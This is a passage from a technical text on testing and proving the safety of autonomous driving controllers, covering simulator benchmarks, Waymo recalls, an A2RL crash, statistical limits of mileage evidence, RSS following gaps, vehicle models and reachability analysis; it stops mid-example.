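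These results are striking, but both tests compare the car's performance with its performance on the same stretch of road with no obstacle. The drop from 100 points on the open road to 0 therefore reflects both an unfamiliar object and an unfamiliar task, which is to stop and wait. This is a fair test of whether the car will stop in an emergency, but it can't separate the effect of the object's unfamiliar appearance from that of the new task.

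The roadworks tests isolate a cause much better. When the group removed the main warning sign and left the rest of the site in place, TransFuser++ fell from 33.15 points to 0, and SimLingo from 75.74 to 56.12. Removing the traffic cones took PlanT 2.0 from 100 to 0. The obstruction was still there each time, so the controllers had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a sign or a row of cones rather than to the obstruction itself. PlanT 2.0 also swerved unnecessarily around a single mailbox on the centre line, which was out of its way but stood roughly where a cone would.

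SimLingo, which can describe its driving in words, had particular trouble with people walking along its lane. Its score fell from 98.50 to 19.68, and it hit someone in 87% of cases. Its descriptions often mentioned following a car or cyclist that did not exist.

Some scores make the driving look better or worse than it was. When stickers or snow covered part of a stop sign, SimLingo's stop violations rose from 6% to 33% of runs. It still recognised the signs, but it stopped further back from the line, which CARLA counts as a fault. UniAD, one of the weaker controllers, improved by 84.2% on steering around unfamiliar objects, but this was a rise from about 7 points to 13. Watching the failed runs and checking the raw scores helps in interpreting such percentages. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to the simulator, since they regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient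 for robustness on the road.

### Unfamiliar cities and disturbed commands

Changing one thing at a time in an artificial town identifies causes well, but in a new city many things differ at once. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) took planners trained on traffic from North America and Singapore and tested them in 1,182 scenes from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. The planners receive the positions of other road users directly, so the test leaves out cameras and lidar.

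Drones filmed the traffic from above, so the recordings include road users that a car's own sensors would miss, such as a cyclist behind a truck. Many simulators are built from car sensor recordings and omit these road users. If the planner leaves the recorded path in such a simulator, it can drive through the cyclist's position without registering a collision, and its safety score will be too high.

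The group's second test stays with the familiar data and disturbs the planner's steering and acceleration commands. In the "jitter" version, the simulator adds a fresh random error at every step. In the "drift" version, the error persists for a while, as it would in a crosswind or with a misaligned wheel:

x(k+1) = x(k) − θ x(k) Δt + σ √Δt ε(k)

Here x is the error added to the command, Δt is the time step, ε is a fresh random number and σ sets the strength of the disturbance. The error decays towards zero at a rate of θ = 2 per second, so it fades over about half a second. The scores in the table are out of 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort. The last two columns show results under the strongest disturbance.

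| Planner | Method | Familiar data | New cities | Jitter | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.87 | 72.57 | 88.40 | 87.08 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written rules | 92.84 | 48.07 | 76.46 | 70.45 |
| PLUTO | imitation plus rules | 92.88 | 36.74 | 67.87 | 63.39 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.87 | 37.49 | 63.40 | 52.90 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.27 | 34.00 | 51.97 | 42.69 |

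Four of the five planners score within 4 points of each other on familiar data, but they are up to 36 points apart in the new cities. The hand-written rules lost almost half their score here, where nobody had adapted them to the new scenes. This is another reason not to conclude much from the 1.8% in Fail2Drive.

The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, failed mostly by making too little progress. It covered about half the distance of the recorded human driver but avoided causing a collision in 89.25% of scenes, the same as CaRL. Diffusion Planner made about as little progress and avoided causing a collision in only 78.93% of scenes. The two planners' total scores differ by 11 points, but total scores give little indication of whether a car stood still or hit someone.

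Drift harmed every planner more than jitter did, even though the drifting error is typically half as large. For a steering-rate setting of σ = 0.3, the jitter has a standard deviation of 0.3 rad/s, while the drift's settles at σ/√(2θ) = 0.15 rad/s. Jitter errors are independent and partly cancel out, but an error that keeps the same sign for half a second moves the car sideways, and the error then compounds. In one run, Diffusion Planner drifted from the middle of its lane over several seconds and ended up in oncoming traffic.

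CaRL's large lead doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is safer than imitation. CaRL is the only planner of its kind in the test, and its training reward closely resembles the benchmark's score. Canevaro and colleagues also used looser limits to score driving in the new cities. For instance, a car could stray 3 m outside the drivable area, instead of 0.3 m, before it counted as a violation. They loosened the limits because the human drivers in the recordings would otherwise have scored only 65, down from about 90.

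The recorded traffic doesn't react to the planner, so a car behind will not slow down for it. When simulated cars did react, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.74 to 63.03. Part of the lower score seems to come from other cars not reacting to it.

### Emergencies in realistic images

A camera-based controller may behave differently on real images than on CARLA's graphics. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, therefore built a simulator from real driving recordings. It can show a recorded street from new viewpoints and with its contents rearranged. Their emergency scenarios imitate those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. End-to-end planners that did very well on ordinary recordings showed critical flaws when they had to drive in these scenarios.

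Someone still had to design each scenario by hand. *Gen-NCAP*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (July 2026), presents a simulator in which an engineer types a description of the emergency. One model generates a 3D object from the text, another chooses a sensible place for it in a recorded street, and a video model then repairs blur and badly fitting edges. The published test has 300 interactive scenarios of 8 types and a fine-grained measure of collisions.

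Gen-NCAP therefore tests how a controller reacts to lifelike images of an imminent crash, which neither Fail2Drive nor Shift & Drift can do. However, a video model that repairs an image might also add or remove a detail that affects the controller. An engineer could check for this by recreating a few real near-crashes in the simulator and comparing the controller's commands in the real and simulated versions.

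### Waymo's recalls and its crash rate

Cars on real roads meet emergencies that no test designer thought of. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The resulting recall often changes only software or operating rules, so the cars may never visit a workshop.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and nobody was hurt. TransFuser++ also detected the danger at the blocked road and did not stop.

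The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain, using weather rules and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

A second group of failures involved freeway roadworks. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp in one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo blamed software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, began to resume freeway service on 25 June and had updated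 every driverless car by 29 June.

Neither filing attributes the failures to a neural network. The "and/or" in the second filing also makes it unclear how many cars failed to recognise the roadworks and how many recognised them but chose badly.

The problem came back, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to a later filing cited in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department noted that the latest incidents had come after the corrections for those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway service across the country and filed two more recalls. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars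 over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes.

The other November recall did follow a crash. A police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle.

In December 2025 Waymo also claimed "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Judging that claim requires knowing which roads, drivers and crashes it compares. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) gives some independent support for the general trend. It found that Waymo's crashes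 in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

A low crash rate and serious recalls are compatible because the rate is an average over all miles, and most miles are ordinary. Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles everywhere. A robotaxi has 0.1 on 99.9% of its miles, but 50 on the remaining 0.1%, where there are roadworks or floods. Its overall rate is

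0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 50 ≈ 0.15 crashes per million miles

This is 85% below the human rate, even though the robotaxi is 50 times as dangerous as a human in the rare conditions. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any fleet. Crash counts also leave out near misses, such as a car narrowly missing workers as it drives through roadworks. Pedestrian injury figures are of very little use for judging safety on freeways, where few people walk. A regulator can therefore accept the company's average and still keep its cars off the freeway.

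### The collision at Imola

On 5 September 2026, five driverless single-seaters started a 12-lap A2RL race at Imola in Italy, the league's first outside Abu Dhabi. The teams had tested there for only ten days. TUM's car dropped out with a brake problem around the formation lap. Unimore Racing's car then led, and PoliMOVE's car reached 252.3 km/h as it closed in, according to Il Messaggero. Late in the race, the leader stopped suddenly and PoliMOVE's car ran into it. Al Zaabi reports in *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut* that both cars were out and Kinetiz won by almost 11 seconds.

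There is little public evidence about why the leading car stopped. Il Messaggero mentions only a technical problem. The Motorsport.com article *A2RL's first international race brings autonomous thrills to legendary circuit* attributes the stop to a sensor failure that effectively blinded the car and triggered its safety protocols. It adds that PoliMOVE had been within a second of the leader for the whole race and was too close to swerve. Neither article attributes the stop to a neural network, and both are race reports written without a technical investigation.

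If the Motorsport.com account is right, the leader's safety system worked as intended. A car that can't see should normally stop, but a hard stop creates an emergency for a car less than a second behind. Whether the following car can avoid a crash depends on the gap, its reaction time and how hard both cars brake. Testing the stopping function on an empty track would not have revealed this problem.

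An investigator would need both cars' logs to find the cause, because a late detection, a wrong prediction and a gap that was too short from the start would all look the same on television. The leader's logs would show which sensor failed, whether the other sensors could have taken over for a few seconds, and how hard the car braked. PoliMOVE's logs would show when it first detected the slowing car and how long it took to command full braking.

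### Why mileage cannot settle rare failures

A developer might answer all of this by driving until the record speaks for itself. Suppose each trial of a car fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and it gives the 0.3% bound for 1,000 clean laps. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/N.

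*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. For a developer to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

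Fleets have since grown. According to AutoSpies, Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 cars, which at RAND's non-stop pace would drive 275 million miles in about three and a half months. Mileage now provides useful evidence about the overall death rate of a large fleet, but not about that of a racing team with one car. Even for Waymo, it provides much less evidence about rare situations.

Only encounters with flooded roads count as trials when estimating how often a car fails on them. If a fleet has met 20 floods and handled them all, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate in floods is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. Even 100 million dry miles would not lower that bound.

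The trials also have to be independent, but trials of cars with identical software are not. Seven Waymo cars entered roadworks in the Bay Area on the same day, and they may all have had the same fault. Correlated successes matter more for safety claims, because 1,000 cars passing the same well-marked roadworks provide much less evidence than cars passing 1,000 different sites. Treating the passes at one site as independent makes the bound look far tighter than it is.

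### What a software update does to the count

The rule of three also assumes that p stays the same throughout the trials. An update that changes how the car drives may change p, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. RAND's 100 cars would drive about 1.8 million miles in a month. If their developer updated the software every month, a month without a death would show only that the current version's death rate was below 3 per 1.8 million miles, about 150 times the human rate.

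Many updates probably make the car safer, but each new version needs its own evidence, as Waymo's experience with school buses shows. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some of its cars had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then driven on before the lights went off. It finished installing new software in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

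Those incidents prove that the update did not remove the fault completely. But the fleet was growing and a year of driving followed the update, so it may still have made the fault less frequent. To find out, NHTSA would need the number of incidents per school bus encountered, before and after the update.

Some older evidence still applies after a software update. Brake tests, for example, remain valid if the brakes, tyres and load are the same. A developer can also replay every recorded incident with the new software, and run the old and new versions on the same pairs of simulated routes. If the new version crashes on a route that the old one handled, the update has probably introduced a fault, and the developer can look for it before installing the software in a car. But these tests cover only situations that somebody has already recorded or thought of.

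## Choosing the controller, the vehicle model and the property to prove

A proof can cover situations that nobody has recorded, but only for the controller, vehicle model and property that the engineer chose. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) verified a neural network that steers an F1/10 car using lidar. They proved that the modelled car never comes within 0.3 m of either wall of a corridor during a 7 s run. The proof doesn't cover a longer run, another car in the corridor or a faster motor. Choosing a less demanding property or a simpler model makes a proof easier to find, but may make the result less useful.

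### Writing the property

A property stated in everyday wording is too vague to prove. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) rewrites "never cause a collision in traffic" as never being in a collision during a fixed period. A program can check the new version because it only has to detect contact. But the rewrite changes the claim, since a car that someone rams at a red light now violates it without having caused the collision.

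Signal temporal logic (STL) is a common notation for such claims. It combines conditions on measurable quantities with operators for time. □[a,b] means "at every moment from a to b seconds", ◇[a,b] means "at some moment from a to b seconds", and ∧ means "and". If d_left and d_right are the distances to the two walls in metres, the F1/10 property is

□[0,7] (d_left ≥ 0.3 ∧ d_right ≥ 0.3)

STL also gives each run a score, called its robustness, for how far it was from breaking the rule. Here the score is the smallest distance to either wall during the run, minus 0.3 m. A smallest distance of 0.42 m gives a score of 0.12, and 0.25 m gives −0.05. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) uses such scores to look for failures in a simulator. An optimiser keeps changing the scenario to lower the score, and a score below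 zero means it has found a violation. Finding no violation does not prove that the rule always holds.

Engineers can easily write a formula that doesn't mean what they intended. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give a collision rule for a highway with two other cars. As printed, it joins the distance conditions for both cars with "and", so a car breaks the rule only if it is too close to both at once, and hitting just one is allowed. An engineer can catch this kind of mistake by applying the formula to a few deliberate crashes.

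A race car needs at least three properties, one of which is staying on the track. *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the car's position by its distance s along the racing line and its sideways offset n from that line. The car is on the track if n_right(s) ≤ n ≤ n_left(s). These limits lie inside the real track edges because the equations follow a single point and the car's body extends beyond it.

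Another is keeping clear of other cars. *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* (2026) draws an ellipse around each opponent j and requires the car to stay outside it:

((s − s_j)/a)² + ((n − n_j)/b)² ≥ 1

Here a is half the ellipse's length and grows with the closing speed, and b is half its width. The guarantee fails if the opponent's predicted position is wrong. When both cars travel at the same speed, even at 250 km/h, the closing speed is zero and the ellipse shrinks to its minimum length, so the ellipse alone leaves little room if the leader brakes suddenly.

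The third property, always having a safe stop available, is awkward to write in STL. A formula describes what the car does during a run, but this property concerns what the car could do instead. Engineers therefore replace it with a condition that they can check immediately:

□ (D ≥ vρ + v²/(2b))

Now D is the free distance ahead, v the speed, ρ the reaction time and b the deceleration the brakes are guaranteed to deliver. A controller that brakes before this condition fails can keep it true indefinitely, so the condition is an invariant. But it only protects against collisions with stationary objects, because another car can move into the free space.

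The notation also affects whether the formula includes the vehicle model. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) explains that STL began as a language for monitoring recorded signals, so an STL formula contains no description of the car. Differential dynamic logic instead puts the car's equations in the formula, so a reader can see which model the claim depends on.

### Why "never collide" needs a rule of responsibility

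No controller can guarantee that a car will never collide if other drivers can do anything they like. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) shows this with a car surrounded by other cars on a highway. If they close in, the car cannot avoid a collision, and the only way to rule out this situation is to keep the car parked.

The three researchers, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose a narrower goal called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). An RSS car should never cause an accident, and it should allow for reasonable mistakes by others. They start from five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

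Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains how mathematical rules for safe driving lead to proofs. Each rule pairs a condition that the car can check now, such as a minimum gap, with a response, such as braking to a halt. The proof shows that the car will not collide if the condition holds, it responds as specified, and other drivers behave within stated limits. Hasuo's proof for following another car, for example, does not cover the car ahead stopping instantly because a comet hit it.

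The claim "never collide" then becomes "never hit the car in front, as long as it brakes no harder than a stated limit". This can be proved, but the theorem is still true if the car in front brakes harder and the cars collide. Hasuo accepts that human drivers won't always keep to the limits and argues that RSS can at least establish who was liable. That may be enough for a court or an insurer, but a passenger also needs to know how often other drivers exceed the limits. A manufacturer could make its cars look blameless by choosing convenient limits, which is a good reason for regulators to set them, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose.

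Racing has its own rules of responsibility. Under the rules that Prignoli and colleagues formalise, an overtaking car gains the right of way once it is close enough behind the leader and far enough to one side. The leader must then leave room on that side if there was room at that moment, but the overtaking car is still responsible for avoiding contact. *ARGOS* (2024) also makes the overtaking car responsible for keeping a safety distance, and it limits how often the leader may block. A proof about overtaking could therefore assume that the leader leaves room, but it needs a separate assumption about how hard the leader may brake, because Prignoli and colleagues' rules don't limit this.

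### How close a car can follow at 70 m/s

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the RSS formula gives the smallest safe gap:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and then it brakes at b_r or more. The front car brakes at b_f or less. If the result is negative, the formula gives a gap of zero.

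In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car accelerates until it reacts and then brakes at only b_r. If the front car can brake harder than the rear car, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped. Comparing the two stopping distances, as the formula does, is therefore enough. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves the rule.

Suppose both cars travel at 70 m/s (252 km/h) and the rear car reacts in 0.1 s, without accelerating during that time. Then a = 0, and the gap is v_r ρ + v_r²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f).

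| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Calculation (m) | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s² | 20 m/s² | 7 + 122.5 − 122.5 | 7 m |
| 15 m/s² | 20 m/s² | 7 + 163.3 − 122.5 | about 48 m |
| 20 m/s² | stops at once | 7 + 122.5 | about 130 m |
| 15 m/s² | stops at once | 7 + 163.3 | about 170 m |

The required gap depends much more on braking than on reaction time. Halving the reaction time shortens the gap by 3.5 m, but losing a quarter of the rear car's braking lengthens it by about 41 m. The gap also roughly doubles, from 7 m to about 14 m, if the rear car is only 2 m/s faster and both cars brake at 20 m/s².

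Hasuo stresses that the proof assumes the front car can brake harder than the rear car, though the formula also works if they brake equally hard. If the front car brakes at 15 m/s² and the rear car at 20 m/s², the formula gives a gap of zero. But the rear car closes by about 0.3 m before its stronger brakes take effect, so it would hit the front car if it started 0.2 m behind.

At this speed, a 7 m gap is a tenth of a second. Following that closely is safe only if the leader can't brake harder than the follower and can't hit anything. Identical cars make equal braking plausible, but their tyres may differ in wear and temperature. A leader that hits a wall or a spinning car can stop far more abruptly than its brakes allow. A gap of one second, or 70 m, would cover the 48 m case but not a leader that stops instantly. PoliMOVE's car was reportedly closer than that at Imola.

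Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that assuming the worst about the leader, an infinite b_f, would prevent normal traffic, because a car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. It would also make racing pointless, because a car that had to stay 130 m or more behind the leader could not get close enough to attempt a pass.

Organisers could instead limit how hard a car may brake when it stops because of a fault. With a limit of 10 m/s², a follower that can brake at 15 m/s² would close by only about 0.15 m. But the faulty car would then need 245 m to stop instead of 122.5 m, and if its sensors have failed, it could not detect obstacles over that distance. Organisers would have to weigh the danger of this longer stop against the danger of a collision from behind.

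Overtaking also needs a rule for sideways distance, because the gap along the track must shrink to zero. In RSS, as Hekmatnejad and colleagues formalise it, a situation is dangerous only when the cars are too close both along and across the road. An overtaking car must therefore move far enough to one side before the gap along the track falls below the minimum. If that minimum is 48 m, the car must pull out long before it benefits from the leader's slipstream.

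### Where the vehicle equations stop holding

The simplest common plant model is the kinematic bicycle, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. It assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points:

ẋ = v cos(θ + β)
ẏ = v sin(θ + β)
θ̇ = (v/l_r) sin β
β = arctan(l_r tan δ / (l_f + l_r))

A dot over a variable means its rate of change. The car's centre of mass is at (x, y), θ is its heading, v its speed and δ its steering angle. The distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles are l_f and l_r, and β is the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. The equations don't include mass or friction, so the modelled car can turn as tightly at 250 km/h as at walking pace.

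*Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) treats this model as valid while the sideways acceleration v²/R stays below 0.5μg, where v is the speed, R the radius of the turn and μ the friction coefficient. The limit is based on earlier comparisons with a much more detailed simulation. With μ = 1 it is 4.9 m/s², or about 16 m/s in a corner of 50 m radius, although the tyres could hold the car at 22 m/s. At 70 m/s, the model is valid only in bends with a radius of about 1,000 m or more, so it is of little use for full-size racing.

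The F1/10 study used this model for a car with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. The car's maximum steering angle is 15° and its axles are 0.45 m apart, so its tightest turn has a radius of about 1.7 m. At top speed, that turn produces a sideways acceleration of 3.4 m/s², which is within Polack and colleagues' limit only if μ is above about 0.7. The limit comes from a full-size car, so it is only a rough guide here, but it suggests that a slippery floor could matter even at this low speed.

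Ivanov and colleagues also set β to zero, because most verification tools can't handle the arctangent, and saw no significant loss of accuracy. With β = 0, the equations describe the motion of the middle of the rear axle, which is 0.225 m behind the centre of mass. Anyone relying on the 0.3 m margin should therefore check which point of the car it refers to and whether it allows for the car's width.

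A dynamic bicycle model adds mass, sideways speed and tyre forces:

m(v̇_y + v_x r) = F_f cos δ + F_r
I ṙ = l_f F_f cos δ − l_r F_r

Here m is the car's mass, I its resistance to turning, v_x and v_y its forward and sideways speeds, and r its rate of turn. F_f and F_r are the sideways forces on the front and rear tyres. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) computes them with Pacejka's "magic formula", a curve that engineers fit to tyre measurements. A simplified version is

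F = μN sin(C arctan(Bα))

where N is the load on the tyre, α its slip angle, and B and C are fitted numbers. With B = 10 and C = 1.9, chosen here as an example, the force reaches 79% of its maximum at 3°, peaks at about 6° and falls to 84% at 12°. Past the peak, more slip means less force, and the car begins to drift.

Braking and cornering also share the same grip. Approximately, √(a_x² + a_y²) can't exceed a fixed limit, where a_x is the forward or backward acceleration and a_y the sideways acceleration. If the limit is 20 m/s² and a car uses two-thirds of it to corner, only about 15 m/s² is left for braking. This is one reason the follower in the example above could need 48 m instead of 7 m, even though the cars are identical.

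The more detailed model can improve driving as well as proofs. In simulations for *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017), a planner that accounted for acceleration limits cornered at nearly 1 g. It took corners faster than a kinematic planner, with a smaller maximum sideways error and similar computing time.

Tyre models have drawbacks too. Their parameters depend on the road surface as well as the car, so engineers have to measure or estimate them. Calculating the slip angles also requires dividing by forward speed, so the equations fail as the car comes to a halt. *AMZ Driverless* (2019) therefore blends the dynamic model with the kinematic one at low speeds. A proof that a car can always stop safely has to deal with this low-speed problem, because it must cover the car's motion until its speed reaches zero.

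### Grip, delay and sensor error as bounds or probabilities

No model is exact, so a useful proof has to allow for error. A common way is to add a disturbance w to the equations:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), with w(k) in a set W

Here x is the car's state, u the command and k the time step. The proof must hold for every sequence of disturbances in W. For example, W could allow any friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.1, any delay up to 0.1 s and any position error up to 5 cm. Hoffmann and colleagues cite 50% variations in grip, so a narrow range of friction would be hard to defend.

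Sensor errors can depend strongly on geometry. Suppose a wall is 1 m to the side of the car. A lidar beam that meets it at 15° measures 3.86 m, and one that meets it at 14° measures 4.13 m. A 1° heading error therefore changes the reading by 27 cm, but for a beam pointing straight at the wall the change is less than a millimetre. A single error bound for all beams would be too loose for some or too tight for others.

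Controllers often handle bounded errors with a tube, a region around the planned path that is certain to contain the car. Suppose the steering removes 20% of any sideways error at each step, and disturbances add at most 5 cm. If the error is at most 25 cm now, it is at most 0.8 × 25 + 5 = 25 cm at the next step, so it never exceeds 25 cm. The planner can then keep the planned path 25 cm further from the track edge.

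*Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving and Racing* (2022) uses a tube of this kind, based on a linear approximation of the car, and assumes that its disturbance margin covers the approximation error. Someone judging the guarantee would want evidence for that assumption.

A fixed tube has to be wide enough for the worst corner, which wastes space elsewhere. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann, 2026) lets the tube's size change along the path. The controller allows for bounded errors in the tyre parameters and bounded outside forces, and needs only one extra variable to track the tube. In simulation, the tube grew most where an ordinary controller would have broken its limits.

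*CAPE* (2026) uses a method that needs less computation, setting the margin at the track edge from an estimate of the current prediction error. This is practical at racing speed but gives a weaker guarantee, because small errors so far don't rule out a large one on the next patch of dust.

Engineers can also describe uncertainty with probabilities. *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (2022), a survey of autonomous racing, describes a method that estimates the distribution of the model's errors from data collected around the track. If position errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a margin of 15 cm covers 99.7% of errors at any one moment. But a 7 s run with ten commands a second has 70 such moments, and if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the margin is about 17%. A failure probability is therefore hard to interpret unless the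 reader knows whether it applies to a command, a lap or a whole race.

Real errors often persist, as when a tyre stays cold for several corners, so the true figure could be quite different. Bounds suit quantities with a firm limit, such as a steering angle the hardware can't exceed. Probabilities suit sensor noise better, if there is enough data from the conditions the car will drive in.

### A general network or one built around vehicle dynamics

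A general-purpose neural network has to learn from data how a car's speed, acceleration and steering are related. *Model-Structured Neural Networks to Control the Steering Dynamics of Autonomous Race Cars* (Piccinini, Mungiello and colleagues, 2025) presents MS-NN-steer, a small network with much of that relationship built in.

The network doesn't choose where the car goes. A planner supplies the intended forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and speed over the next 0.45 s, and the network computes the steering angle needed to follow that plan. It starts from the angle that the kinematic model would give for a gentle turn:

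δ = a_y L / v_x²

where L is the distance between the axles. It then adds learned corrections for the way the car's response changes with acceleration and speed. Fifteen small formulas, each for its own range of sideways and forward acceleration, provide these corrections. A final layer combines the results over time, because a car takes a moment to respond to steering. The whole network has 160 adjustable numbers by the group's count.

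The data came from TUM's car in the 2024 A2RL event at Yas Marina. The group trained on parts of one lap and checked the result on a second lap, driven faster and on different tyres. The table shows the typical difference (root mean square error) between the computed and measured steering angles on the second lap.

| Network | Trained on one part of the lap | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
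| General network | 0.327° | 0.229° | 0.217° |
| MS-NN-base (earlier version) | 0.115° | 0.097° | 0.109° |
| MS-NN-steer | 0.097° | 0.091° | 0.103° |

These errors are small, but the steering angles are also small. By the formula above, a car with axles 3 m apart needs a steering angle of only about 0.7° to turn at 70 m/s with a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s². The steering controller that TUM used to win the event had an error of 0.259° on the same lap. That controller also uses vehicle physics, yet the general network had a lower error when trained on two or three parts of the lap. The advantage of MS-NN-steer therefore seems to come from combining physics with fitting to data. The earlier version already had most of this advantage, since the new speed corrections reduced the error by only about 6% with the most training data.

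The comparison probably overstates the advantage of MS-NN-steer. Piccinini and colleagues gave the general network about as many adjustable parameters as MS-NN-steer, which with 30 inputs allows only about five hidden neurons. A larger network might have done better, although it might also have needed more data. They also used the second lap to choose the design of MS-NN-steer and to decide when to stop training, so they had no unused lap for a final test. They compared steering angles on recorded data and left testing the network in control of the car's steering for future work. The Grand Theft Auto experiment showed that a network with a lower error on recordings can drive worse.

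The structure of MS-NN-steer does help an engineer find problems. For example, the formula above divides by the square of the speed. At 70 m/s, an error of 0.1 m/s² in the planned sideways acceleration barely changes the steering angle, but at 1 m/s the same error changes it by 0.3 radians, or about 17°. An engineer can see this risk by reading the formula and set a minimum speed for using the network. In a general network, the same weakness could be spread across many parameters with no individual meaning.

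A readable formula can still be wrong. Some of the learned corrections are cubic functions of speed, which can grow quickly outside the range of the training data, and the structure doesn't guarantee that the car will stay on the track. Smoothness can also make a network easier to analyse. Ivanov and colleagues found that a large network whose output changes smoothly may be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

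To turn the structure into a guarantee, an engineer would first have to prove limits on the steering angle for every plan the network might receive. The proof would then have to cover the planner, the separate feedback steering that corrects the network's errors, and the car, running together in a closed loop.

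## Proving a neural network controller safe over a fixed time

Reachability analysis covers a whole set of starting states at once, whereas a simulator runs the controller and the car from one starting state at a time. The analysis computes where the car could be after the first command, then after the second, and so on up to a fixed time, such as a few seconds after a corner.

### The procedure

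1. Choose the set of starting states and split it into small pieces.
2. For one piece, work out which sensor readings the controller could receive, and bound the commands that the network could give in response.
3. Put those commands into the plant model and compute every state the car could pass through before the next command.
4. Check that none of these states violates the safety property.
5. Take the states at the end of the step as the new starting set and return to step 2. When the time is up, move on to the next piece.

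If every check succeeds for every piece, the property holds for the whole starting set over the whole period. For a 7 s run with ten commands a second, each piece needs 70 rounds.

The third step has to cover the time between commands. A car travelling at 2.4 m/s moves 24 cm in a tenth of a second, so checking only when commands arrive could miss a brief contact with the corner of a wall.

Computers can rarely calculate the reachable set exactly, so they calculate an over-approximation, a larger set that contains every state the car could reach. If this larger set doesn't touch the wall, the car can't hit it. If the set does touch the wall, the calculation is inconclusive, because the car may not be able to reach the states where they overlap. Most research on these methods tries to keep the over-approximation close to the exact set without making the calculation too slow.

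### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest way to bound a network is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with its lowest and highest possible values. Take a network with one input z, two neurons and the output

ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z)

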